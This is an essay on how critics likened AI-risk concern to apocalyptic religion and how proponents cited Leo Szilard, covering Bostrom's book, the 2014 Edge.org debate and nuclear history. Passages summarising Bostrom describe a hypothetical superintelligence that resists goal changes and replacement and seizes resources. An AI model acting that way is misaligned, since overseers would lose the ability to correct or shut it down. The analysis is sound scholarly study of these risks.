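# Apocalyptic religion and Leo Szilard: two historical comparisons in the superintelligence debate of 2014–2017

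## Bostrom's Superintelligence and the two historical comparisons

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every domain. In July 2014 Bostrom, who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, a book about what might happen if people built such an intellect. Until then, discussion of the subject had mostly appeared in conference papers, edited volumes and a few journalistic books, as the policy researcher Miles Brundage noted in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015). Within months newspapers were covering it, and a wide public was arguing about AI risk concern, the view that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe and that work to prevent this should start early.

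Much of the argument was about precedent. In the religion comparison, some critics held that concern about AI risk resembled apocalyptic religion or a cult and therefore deserved distrust. In the Szilard comparison, some proponents pointed to Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction the day after Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power. They said that if Rutherford could be so wrong about his own field, experts who dismiss AI risk may be wrong too.

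### Bostrom's argument

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) begins with a fable. A flock of sparrows decides to raise an owl that will help build nests and watch for the cat. One sparrow suggests learning to tame owls first. The elder replies that finding an owl egg will be hard enough, so they should start there, and the flock flies off to look. The few birds who stay behind find it very difficult to work out how to tame owls without one to practise on.

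Bostrom argues that people dominate the planet because of a modest advantage in general intelligence, and that the fate of the gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Machines that surpassed human brains could gain the same kind of power over humans. He sees no reason for machine intelligence to stop at the human level, because a digital mind would be easy to copy and edit, and its owners could expand its memory and processing power. He follows the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in suggesting that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence.

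The second step is that improvement could feed on itself. Bostrom takes the idea from I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. Good reasoned in 1965 that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine better than any human at all such activities could design better machines still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Bostrom gives this a simple form. The rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort that goes into improving it, which he calls optimization power, divided by the difficulty of improving it, which he calls recalcitrance:

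dI/dt = O / R

Suppose R stays constant. Intelligence grows linearly as long as human engineers supply a steady effort. Past a crossover point, the system does most of the improving, and O rises with I. If O = cI, the equation gives exponential growth. But if R instead rises in proportion to I, because each gain makes the next one harder, it cancels the rise in O and growth is linear again.

Early readers questioned this point. Brundage cites the economist Robin Hanson, who thought "intelligence" was a name for many separate mental skills, so there was no one place to improve it and no plausible way for one project to get far ahead of the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found little evidence that spending on a technology, a proxy for effort, has much effect on how fast it progresses. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suspected that exponentially growing complexity might block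 machines and humans alike, which in Bostrom's terms would be steeply rising recalcitrance. Brundage, who admired the book, conceded that it "hardly settles the issue".

Speed matters to the argument because it bears on who would be left to correct a mistake. If one project pulled far enough ahead, it could achieve its goals on a global scale, whatever they were. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, make the same connection: machines may not share human values, and a sudden transfer of control makes that more dangerous. (Luke Muehlhauser then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, a research group that argued for AI risk concern.)

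In his third step, Bostrom argues that a very intelligent machine would not necessarily be wise or kind. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. His orthogonality thesis states that more or less any level of this skill could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence might care only about calculating the digits of pi, or counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Goals like these are easier to program than human flourishing, because a few lines of code can measure how many digits a machine has calculated, but nobody knows how to write a measure of flourishing.

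Bostrom argues that even a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi could be dangerous without any malice, because almost any goal gives its holder the same intermediate aims (the instrumental convergence thesis). The machine would have a reason to preserve itself and to resist changes to its goal, since it would stop calculating if it were destroyed or given a new goal. It would also do better with more intelligence, better technology and more resources, and humans live among those resources. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university seminar handout that sets out the argument as premises, includes the premise that readers most easily overlook, which is that the machine must have the cognitive and physical means to bring the world's resources, including humans, under its control. Without those means, a machine with a badly chosen goal would only be a nuisance.

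Bostrom therefore concludes that people must solve the control problem, which is how to govern what a superintelligence would do, before they build one. They would probably get only one attempt, because an unfriendly superintelligence would stop them from replacing it or changing its preferences. Plain instructions are a poor safeguard. In an example from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, an AI told to keep people safe and happy might entomb them in concrete coffins on heroin drips. Much of the book's second half covers proposals for control and how each could fail.

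In the preface, Bostrom denies suggesting that AI was "on the threshold of a big breakthrough" and calls superintelligence "somewhat likely" within the century. In his first chapter he reports surveys in which the median expert gave human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. He thinks these answers put too little probability on later dates. He also acknowledges that people had been expecting such machines in about twenty years since the 1940s, and that the expected date had receded by one year per year. He remarks that twenty years suits forecasters because it is close enough to win attention and about as long as the rest of their careers, which limits the embarrassment if they are wrong. He concludes only that past overprediction does not prove such machines impossible.

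Bostrom wrote in the preface that many of the book's points were probably wrong, but he rejected the default position, his "null hypothesis", that people could safely ignore the prospect of superintelligence for the time being. His claim was narrower than the one many of his critics went on to attack.

### From the book to the newspapers

The public discussion began slightly before the book. On 1 May 2014, *The Independent* ran an opinion piece by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of a well-known AI textbook. Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) used the film *Transcendence*, then in cinemas, as a starting point and warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake in history".

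Elon Musk, the founder of SpaceX and head of Tesla, brought in a far larger audience. On 3 August he recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and added: "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) also reproduced a second message, in which Musk hoped that humans were not merely the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Users shared and favorited the first message thousands of times, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk*.

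Hawking made his best-known remark in a BBC interview on 2 December. According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he was asked about an upgrade to the system he used to speak, which involved a basic form of AI. He answered that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) gives his reasoning at more length. Like Good, he argued that an AI would redesign itself at an increasing rate, and that humans, held back by slow biological evolution, could not compete. AFP's reporter likened the scenario to the *Terminator* films.

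Most people thus encountered a book-length argument full of "possibly" and "perhaps" as a sentence or two from a celebrity, and this weakened some of the replies. Brundage complained of opinion pieces that answered Musk and Bill Gates, another admirer of the book, by listing what AI could not yet do. Bostrom had acknowledged these limits himself, but argued that control might take so long to work out that research should begin decades ahead. Musk gave $10 million for such research, of which $1.5 million went to a centre led by Bostrom.

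### The two comparisons

To critics, talk of a coming intellect of unlimited power that would either save humanity or end it resembled millenarianism, the belief in an imminent, total transformation of the world. Bostrom partly anticipated this. In *Superintelligence* he avoided the word "singularity", a popular name for the moment when machine progress outruns human understanding, partly because it had acquired an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura". He also worried that religious or political controversies might make the topic taboo for officials, or that an association with charlatanry and hype might lead respected scientists to shun it. Critics made the religious comparison despite his choice of words. Its value depends on how far concern about AI risk actually shared the features of apocalyptic movements, and on whether sharing them is evidence about the machines.

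*Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 article by Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe, gives the Szilard comparison in its usual form. On 11 September 1933 Rutherford, perhaps the world's most eminent nuclear physicist, called the prospect of extracting energy from atoms "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later Szilard thought of a chain reaction set off by neutrons, and within a few years physicists had detailed designs for reactors and bombs. Russell and Dafoe conclude that it "may be unwise" to claim that a powerful technology will never arrive.

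In his line about nukes, Musk was comparing how much harm two technologies could do, while the Szilard comparison concerns how far to trust experts who say that a technology will not come. Bostrom's book also mentions Szilard, but to show how hard it is to make governments act on an unfamiliar danger. Bostrom recounts how Szilard persuaded Eugene Wigner to persuade Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt, and does not use Rutherford's remark in that passage.

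### Inside view, outside view and three related terms

Both comparisons are ways of judging a claim by something other than its content, which forecasters call taking the outside view. Taking the inside view means judging a claim by its own arguments and mechanisms. A couple planning a new kitchen take the inside view when they list the jobs, add up the days and arrive at six weeks. They take the outside view, judging the claim by how similar claims have turned out, when they ask their neighbours, who were also told six weeks and waited three months. The outside view can also rest on the appearance or behaviour of the person making the claim, as when a customer doubts a diagnosis because the mechanic wants cash in advance.

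A reference class is the set of past cases that someone compares a new case to. For the kitchen, it could be every kitchen in the street or only those by the same builder, and the choice may change the prediction. A base rate is the share of cases in the reference class that had a given outcome. If eight of the street's ten kitchens ran late, the base rate of lateness is 80%.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation supports a claim. It is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. For example, if nine in ten visitors arrive with a dripping umbrella when it is raining and one in a hundred do when it is dry, the ratio for rain is 0.9 divided by 0.01, or 90. Multiplying the earlier odds by the ratio gives the updated odds, so a host who had put the odds of rain at 1 to 9 should put them at 10 to 1 after seeing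 a dripping umbrella. An observation that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's belief in the claim, however vivid it is.

Religious-sounding talk about AI is an observation in this sense, and so is an expert's dismissal of AI risk. To judge how strongly either one counts as evidence, a person needs to compare how often it accompanies claims that prove true with how often it accompanies claims that prove false. Rutherford's error is a single case, so it shows that an eminent expert can be wrong but gives no base rate for such errors.

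### Where the comparisons came from

Neither comparison was new in 2014. The historian David Noble had traced what he called the religion of technology back to the start of the last millennium, and had given AI its own chapter. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his early work on virtual reality, did more than any other critic to bring the idea into Silicon Valley. In his 2000 essay "One Half a Manifesto", he attacked a set of beliefs he named "cybernetic totalism", including the belief that computers would soon overtake people and transform life on Earth. At this stage the charge of dogma came with an inside-view argument about computers, as Lanier also argued that software was not improving to match the rapid gains in hardware speed.

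Ten years later Lanier openly made the charge of religion in an opinion piece for *The New York Times*. The blog post *Jaron Lanier Wants to Secularize AI* on The Frailest Thing quotes its central sentence: "What we are seeing is a new religion, expressed through an engineering culture." Lanier advised engineers to keep religious ideas out of their work. In May 2011 the podcaster Nikola Danaylov, who wrote as Socrates, interviewed him about his claim that the singularity was a new religion for geeks (*Jaron Lanier*, 2011). Danaylov disagreed with the claim and found Lanier's reasoning weaker in conversation than in his book.

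The catchphrase "the Rapture for nerds" came from science fiction. Ken MacLeod used it in his novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), alluding to the Christian belief that the faithful will rise to heaven before the end. The science journalist John Horgan credited MacLeod with the phrase in a 2008 essay, in which he called the singularity a religious vision rather than a scientific one. In 2012, Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross published a novel titled *The Rapture of the Nerds*. The joke mostly mocked the hopes of people who expected to upload their minds and live forever, so a critic who used it against Bostrom had to adapt it to someone who expected that the machines might kill everybody.

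The other comparison goes back to a general complaint that experts misjudge technology. In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke described two ways they do this. In a failure of nerve, they have all the relevant facts but cannot accept where those facts lead. Clarke's examples include the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who argued against heavier-than-air flight shortly before the Wright brothers flew. In a failure of imagination, experts do not allow for vital facts that are still undiscovered. By Clarke's definitions, the Szilard story fits failure of imagination better, though its admirers tend to tell it as a failure of nerve. In 1933 nobody knew of nuclear fission, which chemists in Berlin discovered only in 1938.

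Yudkowsky brought nuclear physics into the AI debate. His chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" appeared in 2008 in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume that Bostrom co-edited. It cites Rutherford's "moonshine" remark and then describes how Enrico Fermi's team stacked uranium and graphite into the first reactor, on a squash court in Chicago in December 1942. Whether the reaction grew depended on k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes. Below 1 a reaction dies out, and above 1 it grows. The team added layer after layer with no dramatic effect until k reached about 1.0006, at which point the reaction doubled roughly every two minutes. Yudkowsky concluded that slow progress in building something is weak evidence of how fast it will go once built, and that a self-improving AI might have a similar threshold. This is an inside-view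 argument, because it uses the physics as a model for Good's intelligence explosion. The outside-view argument uses Rutherford's mistake as a warning about experts, with Szilard as the man who proved him wrong, and it became prominent only after Bostrom's book.

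## November 2014: Lanier and Russell on Edge.org

The two comparisons seem to have first appeared in the same discussion in November 2014, on Edge.org, a website where the literary agent John Brockman publishes conversations with scientists and writers. Lanier had visited Brockman in San Francisco with the news reports about Musk and Hawking on his mind, and talked for an hour without interruption. Brockman published the talk on 14 November. In his introduction, he mentioned Bostrom's book and invited comments of up to 500 words "on, but not limited to, Lanier's piece", so commenters could respond to each other instead of to Lanier. The list of commenters has eighteen names, including Stuart Russell's.

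### Lanier's religious parallels

In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) separates the techniques of AI from the story that they are leading to a new form of life that will surpass people and endanger them. He likes the techniques and thinks it would be ridiculous to tell anyone not to study deep learning. He had himself been chief scientist of a company that Google bought for its work on recognising faces. But he objects to the story, which he says "adds a layer of religious thinking to what otherwise should be a technical field".

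Lanier draws several parallels with religion. Believers in the story expect a threshold, "an end of days", after which the new being would soon hold supreme power. The being resembles a superstitious kind of god, one that runs the world, that people might pray to or influence, and that they should hold in "terrified awe". Lanier also sees a priesthood. He says organised religions have often told people to serve a deity when in practice they were serving an elite. He sees the same arrangement in the digital economy, where ordinary people supply the data that AI services need and most of the money goes to whoever runs the biggest computers. He compares this to labourers building pyramids for a god and enriching the god's priests.

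Lanier thinks this came about when technically minded people rejected traditional religion, looked for a more scientific framework, and then re-created the old superstitions inside it. This is a debunking argument, meaning an argument that people hold a belief for reasons unrelated to its truth. He gives no names or cases to support it.

The first two parallels are weak evidence about the machines. Anyone who concluded on purely technical grounds that a machine might far surpass people would also expect a threshold and a very powerful being, so the claim would have these features whether it was true or false. The priesthood parallel would be more informative because it concerns who gains from the belief, but it fits the people worried about superintelligence badly. In Lanier's account, the people who profit own large computer systems, while Bostrom ran a university institute that urged such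 people to be careful.

Lanier mainly blames a "domineering subculture" of technologists who have long taught that computers will inevitably overtake people. Many of them welcome the prospect. He counts Musk and Hawking among those who are horrified by it, and he thinks both groups have accepted the same myth. He is gentler with the worriers, though. He says he respects both men and that their alarm may even be useful as a call for people to take more control.

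In his comparison with apocalyptic religion, Lanier names no movement that expected the end of the world and gives no predicted date that passed, so the comparison supplies no base rate. He still considered humanlike machines likely by around 2100, according to the blog Utopia or Dystopia, which drew on a *Vanity Fair* article by Kurt Andersen. That is only a generation later than the date by which Bostrom's median expert was 90% confident of human-level machine intelligence.

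### The harms Lanier infers

Most of the talk is about the damage Lanier thinks the myth does now. One example is the AI winter, when funding for the field collapses. He says that every few years people promise fully autonomous cars or machines that can really converse, and that when the promises fail, start-ups and careers fail too. This is the closest he comes to a record of failed prophecy, though the promises are about products and he does not count them either.

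Another is bad interfaces. People who believe a program is intelligent tend to accept its description of them. Lanier's example is Netflix, whose recommendations, he thinks, distract viewers from how few films they can stream. Nobody can tell whether Amazon is measuring customers' tastes or manipulating them, because it learns what people like from customers who have already followed its recommendations. To measure taste properly, it would have to observe people its recommendations had never reached.

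Lanier is most concerned about unpaid work, and uses machine translation as his example. For three decades researchers tried and failed to find a compact algorithm that could translate with the help of two dictionaries. In the 1990s, researchers at IBM and elsewhere found that a program could produce usable text by matching a new document, phrase by phrase, against a very large collection of human translations. Because slang and news change daily, the services need fresh examples every day from millions of translators, who are paid nothing for them. Lanier rejects the comparison between these translators and the makers of buggy whips, whose trade the car destroyed, because nobody needed buggy whips any more, whereas the translation services would stop working without the translators. He argues that calling the result an artificial intelligence hides their contribution.

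A reader could accept that all these harms are real and still think a superintelligence would be dangerous. Two weeks later, Utopia or Dystopia interpreted the passage about priests and pyramids mainly as a warning about economic power, and that reading fits the text.

Lanier addresses the danger itself with a thought experiment that does not depend on religion. Suppose someone designs a cheap assassination drone that anyone can make on a 3-D printer. In one case, teenagers or terrorists print swarms of them and kill people at random, and in the other, an AI does. Lanier says the difference hardly matters, because the harm comes from the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world, and society would have to control the drones either way. This is a reasonable point about drones, but he gives both attackers the same weapon at the start, and Bostrom was worried about a system that could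 find means its makers had not thought of.

### Brooks's centuries

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, was also on Brockman's list. Three days before Lanier's talk appeared, he had argued in an essay on Robohub, *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years".

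Brooks's reasons came from building robots. Deep learning, the technique behind most of the recent progress, let a program recognize a cat in a picture but gave it no concept of a cat and no goals of its own. A Roomba can find its way around moved furniture and circle a dirty patch until the noise of dirt in its suction system dies down, but it cannot distinguish a person from a table leg and has no concept of a house. Brooks also noted that people had flown winged machines for over a century before researchers at MIT got one to land on a branch as a bird does, which took new mathematics as well as faster computers. He expected that a machine able to outwit humans would need many harder advances, which would occupy thousands of scientists and engineers for, "most likely, centuries".

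Unlike Lanier, Brooks cites a study of past predictions, in which Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 forecasts, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. They found no difference between expert and non-expert predictions, and a strong tendency to put the date 15 to 25 years ahead. Brooks concludes that people "just guess". The study is outside-view evidence against anyone who promises AI in twenty years. It also counts against Brooks, who was an expert giving a date. He partly concedes this when he calls the time scale "a completely open question".

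MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) praised Brooks's essay for dispelling myths about the current state of the field. It also complained that people who tested image-processing algorithms for a living were tempted to mistake Bostrom and Hawking for technophobes afraid of an evil robot uprising. The complaint is partly fair, because Brooks wrote throughout about malevolence, while Bostrom's example of a machine that calculates digits of pi doesn't involve any.

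### Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine"

Russell's comment begins with 3 March 1939, when Szilard demonstrated that neutrons could cause fission in uranium. Szilard later wrote that he switched everything off, went home, and had very little doubt that the world was "headed for grief". Russell then goes back to Rutherford's "moonshine" remark and the idea Szilard had the next day, 12 September 1933. Citing the historian Richard Rhodes, Russell adds that the idea came to Szilard while he was crossing a road near Russell Square in London.

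From these dates Russell draws his inference. Between an authority's statement that a technology is impossible and the insight that makes it possible, he writes, the gap "may sometimes be measured not in centuries, as Rod Brooks suggests, but in hours". So the Szilard comparison entered this discussion as a reply to Brooks's estimate. Russell never names Lanier, and he does not mention religion, gods or priests. The word "myths" in his title looks like a nod to Lanier's, but nothing in the comment disputes that AI risk concern resembles a faith. (Russell even uses old stories himself. He compares a badly instructed machine to the genie in the lamp and to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.)

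The Szilard story only partly answers Brooks. Russell counts the hours between Rutherford's speech and Szilard's idea, while Brooks estimates the centuries until a working machine exists. By Russell's own dates, Szilard needed another five and a half years to reach the 1939 experiment. Brooks also had not said that intelligent machines were impossible. The two men disagree about how many discoveries are still missing. If AI lacked one or two central insights, as atomic power did in 1933, someone might supply them at any time, and an estimate of centuries could suddenly prove far too long. If it lacked hundreds of separate pieces of engineering, a single insight like Szilard's would not supply them. The Szilard story shows that the first situation can occur, but not which situation AI researchers were in.

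Russell took the phrase "miracle of understanding", his name for the decisive insight, from Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft who was also on Brockman's list. GeekWire reported that Myhrvold, still speaking of miracles in 2025, told an audience that AI needed at least one more and that he had at various times thought it needed three to five.

Russell says that none of this proves AI will be the end of the world, but that no one needs a proof, only "a convincing argument pointing to a more-than-infinitesimal possibility". He grants that many arguments for alarm are unconvincing, especially those that extrapolate Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) or imagine that a machine will spontaneously become conscious and evil. He thinks many of the Edge contributors were answering these and ignoring better arguments from Bostrom and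 from Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who had made an early case for instrumental convergence in 2008.

The rest of Russell's comment supplies such an argument, which does not depend on the comparison with Szilard. Like Bostrom, Russell fears a machine that is very good at pursuing a badly specified goal. He adds that leaving something out of the goal is worse than it sounds, because of how optimization works. If a system chooses values for n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, where k is smaller than n, it will often push the remaining variables to extremes.

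For example, a factory's control program might set two numbers, the factory's output and the water it draws from a river, so n = 2. Its objective depends only on output, so k = 1. If output can be at most the square root of the water drawn, the program scores highest by drawing the whole river. The last litres add almost no output, but the program still draws them because its objective doesn't include the state of the river.

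Russell wants AI researchers to change their goal from pure intelligence to intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values", and to treat alignment as part of their ordinary work, as fusion researchers treat containment. He does not ask for regulation of basic research, which he considers infeasible and misdirected. He ends by returning to Szilard's phrase, saying that the world need not be headed for grief.

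### The other commenters and MIRI's reply

MIRI responded to the Edge discussion on 18 November, before Russell added his comment. Its response, *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"*, addresses one claim each from the physicist Lee Smolin, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the technology writer Kevin Kelly. None of the claims involves apocalyptic religion or Rutherford.

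Smolin thought the case for worry was only a prediction from Moore's law. MIRI replied that it did not argue from Moore's law and was not confident of any date. In a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists, the median estimates were a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. MIRI and Bostrom both put more weight on later years than the scientists did.

Pinker wrote that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He argued that natural selection gave some primates a taste for domination, which a machine need not share. MIRI welcomed this as agreement with the orthogonality thesis, but replied, citing instrumental convergence, that a machine with no wish to dominate could still take over. Pinker's argument resembles Lanier's in that both explain the fear by what people project onto machines. Pinker repeated the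 argument in Edge's *What do you think about machines that think?* (2015), where he came closer to Lanier's vocabulary by referring to "our techno-prophets". Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, answered the same question for Edge. He objected that both utopian and dystopian visions of AI assume a future "quite unlike anything history has given us". This outside-view argument is closer to a base rate than anything in Lanier's talk.

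Kelly's *Why I Don't Worry About a Super AI* treats AI risk as an engineering problem. AI researchers told him that their inputs, such as processors and data, were growing exponentially, but they could show no such growth in intelligence and had no way to measure it. He concluded that people would have decades to correct any AI whose decisions they disliked. He also doubted that an AI would gain anything by making itself unalterable, and MIRI again replied by citing instrumental convergence. Kelly said that no AI had yet made a decision its creators regretted. MIRI's counterexample was the automated trading programs that nearly bankrupted Knight Capital before anyone could react. Oddly, Kelly counted Lanier among the people who had "raised an alarm about AI".

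MIRI mentions Lanier only in a note about the drones. It objects that saying the AI matters little beside the actuator is like saying that humans rule the planet because of their actuators and not their intelligence. The post doesn't mention religion, perhaps because MIRI had chosen to correct mistakes about its argument, and Lanier's charge was about the people who found such arguments persuasive. The survey dates were relevant to that charge, since millenarian movements expect the great change soon and MIRI said it expected human-level AI later than the field's leading scientists did. But MIRI used the dates only to correct Smolin.

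## 1933 to 1945, examined in 2015: was Szilard right, and was he ignored?

By the time Russell told the Szilard story on Edge.org, MIRI had started to check it. In April 2014 the researcher Katja Grace interviewed a historian of nuclear weapons for MIRI, and in October 2015 MIRI published her 72-page case study, *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons*. In its announcement, *New report*, MIRI explained that people had cited Szilard as someone who foresaw a highly disruptive technology years in advance and "successfully acted to reduce the risk". MIRI wanted to know whether this was true, and whether the episode held lessons for people preparing for advanced AI. It listed five conclusions and warned that they had "not been separately vetted". Historians' accounts support most of them and make Szilard a more complicated precedent than the one Russell used.

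### What Rutherford dismissed

Rutherford spoke at a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester on 11 September 1933. The next day's *Times* reported that he said people who hoped to get power from transforming atoms were "talking moonshine". Today in Science History, a collection of quotations, records a blunter *New York Herald Tribune* headline that began "Atom Powered World Absurd".

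The rest of the *Times* report concerns one method. The physics blog Backreaction reproduces the report in *Advent calendar #23* (2011) and explains that John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had just built an accelerator that fired protons at atoms. Rutherford granted that a proton could set off a reaction that released far more energy than the proton had carried, but said that "on the average" nobody could expect a gain. Protons and nuclei are both positively charged and repel each other, so very few protons enter a nucleus. As an invented example, suppose firing each proton takes one unit of energy, a hit releases 50 units, and one proton in a million hits. An experimenter who puts in a million units gets 50 back. The bloggers consider the remark "perfectly reasonable" as a judgement on this method, which they compare to fuelling an engine with antimatter made at CERN.

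The historian of science John Jenkin defended Rutherford on different grounds in a 2011 article, "Atomic Energy is 'Moonshine': What did Rutherford Really Mean?". According to *Advent calendar #23*, Jenkin argues that Rutherford knew there might be ways to release nuclear energy, especially with neutrons, and suggests that he deliberately played down the prospect to delay a weapon he dreaded. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also reports that Rutherford feared the energy might be released before people had learned to live in peace. This fear does not prove that he hid his opinion, and Jenkin's suggestion is hard to test. But if Jenkin is right, the best-known example of an expert failing to see what was possible is an expert who hid what he knew, so it tells us little about how well experts judge such things. If Jenkin is wrong, Rutherford was right about protons but generalized too far.

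### Szilard's idea

Szilard had fled Berlin at the end of March 1933. By September he was living in a hotel on Russell Square and had arranged to start work in physiology, because he thought biology might be the next interesting field. Rutherford's remark annoyed him, and in the usual story he had his answer within a day. But his biographer William Lanouette says in the Nuclear Museum's *William Lanouette’s Interview* (2014) that Szilard walked around the squares of Bloomsbury and had the idea "after a week or two", while waiting at a traffic light on Southampton Row. Russell measured the gap in hours. The evidence may not be that precise, but his argument would be almost as strong if the gap were two weeks.

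The idea depended on the neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered only the year before. A neutron has no charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. Szilard imagined an element whose nuclei would each absorb one neutron and release two. Those two would enter two more nuclei and free four neutrons, then eight, then sixteen. Ten rounds of doubling turn one neutron into 1,024, and 67 rounds turn it into more than 10^20. A bomb or a power station needs about that large an increase over a single reaction. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, puts it at a factor of more than 10^20.

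In practice, many neutrons cause no further reactions. Suppose each reaction releases two neutrons, but 55% of them escape from the lump or are absorbed by impurities. Each reaction then causes an average of 2 × 0.45 = 0.9 new ones. This number is k, which Fermi's team later monitored in Chicago. A chain with k = 0.9 dies out after about ten reactions in total (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on). In a bigger lump, a smaller share of neutrons escapes. If only 40% are lost, k is 1.2 and the chain grows until something stops it. The smallest lump that can sustain a chain is the critical mass, an idea Szilard also had.

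### The patent and its reception

Szilard filed a patent in 1934. In amendments that June and July, he described the nuclear chain reaction, the critical mass and the possibility of explosives, according to Grace's report, as quoted in *Examples of early action on risks* by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. He did not know of any element that would sustain the reaction.

The historian Grace had interviewed was Alex Wellerstein of the Stevens Institute of Technology, who studies nuclear secrecy. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), he says people often misunderstand this patent. It said, in effect, that a chain reaction would be possible if some nuclear process took in one neutron and produced more than one. It did not describe a fission bomb or a fission reactor. Szilard had in mind something like artificial radioactivity, in which a neutron makes an atom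 unstable and the atom later emits another neutron or two. No experiment supported the patent's ideas. It also relied on hypothetical particles made of two or four neutrons, and some of its reactions would not have released any energy.

Popular accounts tend to leave this out. In *Leo Szilard*, an article for the 125th anniversary of Szilard's birth, Istvan Hargittai writes that Szilard stood at the traffic light and imagined a nucleus that would "split into smaller parts". That is fission, which nobody discovered until five years later.

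Szilard looked for the element he needed without a regular post and with little money. Accounts differ on where he started. Lanouette says the patent mentioned indium, beryllium and uranium. Wellerstein says Szilard wanted to begin with iridium, fifteen places before uranium in the periodic table. He doubts that Szilard would have done well even with funding, because Szilard was better at ideas than at experiments. According to the historian Spencer Weart in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard had not quite reached uranium when the news of fission came.

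Szilard also looked for backers. According to Lanouette, he told the head of General Electric in Britain that he had a power source that would make coal and oil obsolete, and told the Army he had a weapon that would make warfare obsolete. Both thanked him politely. The War Office declined to keep his patent secret, but the Admiralty agreed to in February 1936, with the help of a letter from F. A. Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford. Lanouette writes that Lindemann acted "almost as a courtesy". Szilard warned the Admiralty of bombs "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs".

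Leading British physicists were unimpressed. Weart says this was because they thought the proposed reaction was unworkable, suspected from the patent that Szilard wanted to make money, and found secrecy in science repugnant. They were right about the reaction, since none of the mechanisms Szilard was then considering could have worked. Wellerstein says people at the time took Szilard for "kind of a crank", "perhaps accurately". He sees no good reason why anyone in 1934 should have thought the idea workable.

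Grace first concludes that Szilard got several medium-term predictions right. He foresaw that a chain reaction could work, that it could yield weapons thousands of times as powerful as any then in use, and that these weapons might matter in the war with Germany. This is compatible with Wellerstein's criticism, because Szilard was right about what would follow if a suitable reaction existed, even though he had not found one, as his colleagues correctly said.

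Her second conclusion is that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention. She could not establish which of these Szilard intended. Wellerstein thinks he wanted attention, because a secret filing would force technical and security officials to examine the idea closely, and Szilard did not expect a patent to stop the Germans. Nor could a secret patent prevent other people from having the same idea. Ord notes that the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had it independently in 1934, though Landau made little of it at the time.

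### Fission and the secrecy campaign

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons could split uranium, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out the basic theory within weeks. Physicists had been causing fission in the laboratory since 1934 without recognising it. The chemist Ida Noddack had proposed in 1934 that the nuclei were splitting, but she offered no proof and few people paid attention.

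Once physicists knew about fission, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of the chain reaction within about a week of one another, and Ord concludes that it was by then "very easy to discover". The length of the gap that Russell measured therefore depends on which insight was decisive. It was between a day and two weeks if the decisive insight was the chain reaction, but more than five years if it was fission, without which the chain reaction was only hypothetical. Five years is still far less than Brooks's centuries, but during those years a well-informed physicist could watch Szilard search and reasonably conclude that there was nothing to find.

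Because of his early start, Szilard knew at once to ask how many neutrons each fission releases. He took the question to Fermi at Columbia University and proposed keeping the work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" According to Weart, Fermi thought fission probably released too few neutrons for a chain reaction. Szilard later recalled that they had both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

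Most physicists did not share Szilard's alarm. Badash (1986) studies reactions to fission during 1939, mainly in America, and asks why it led to so little moral or ethical reflection. But Szilard was no longer alone, and he made enough progress over the next few weeks that "ignored" is too strong a word.

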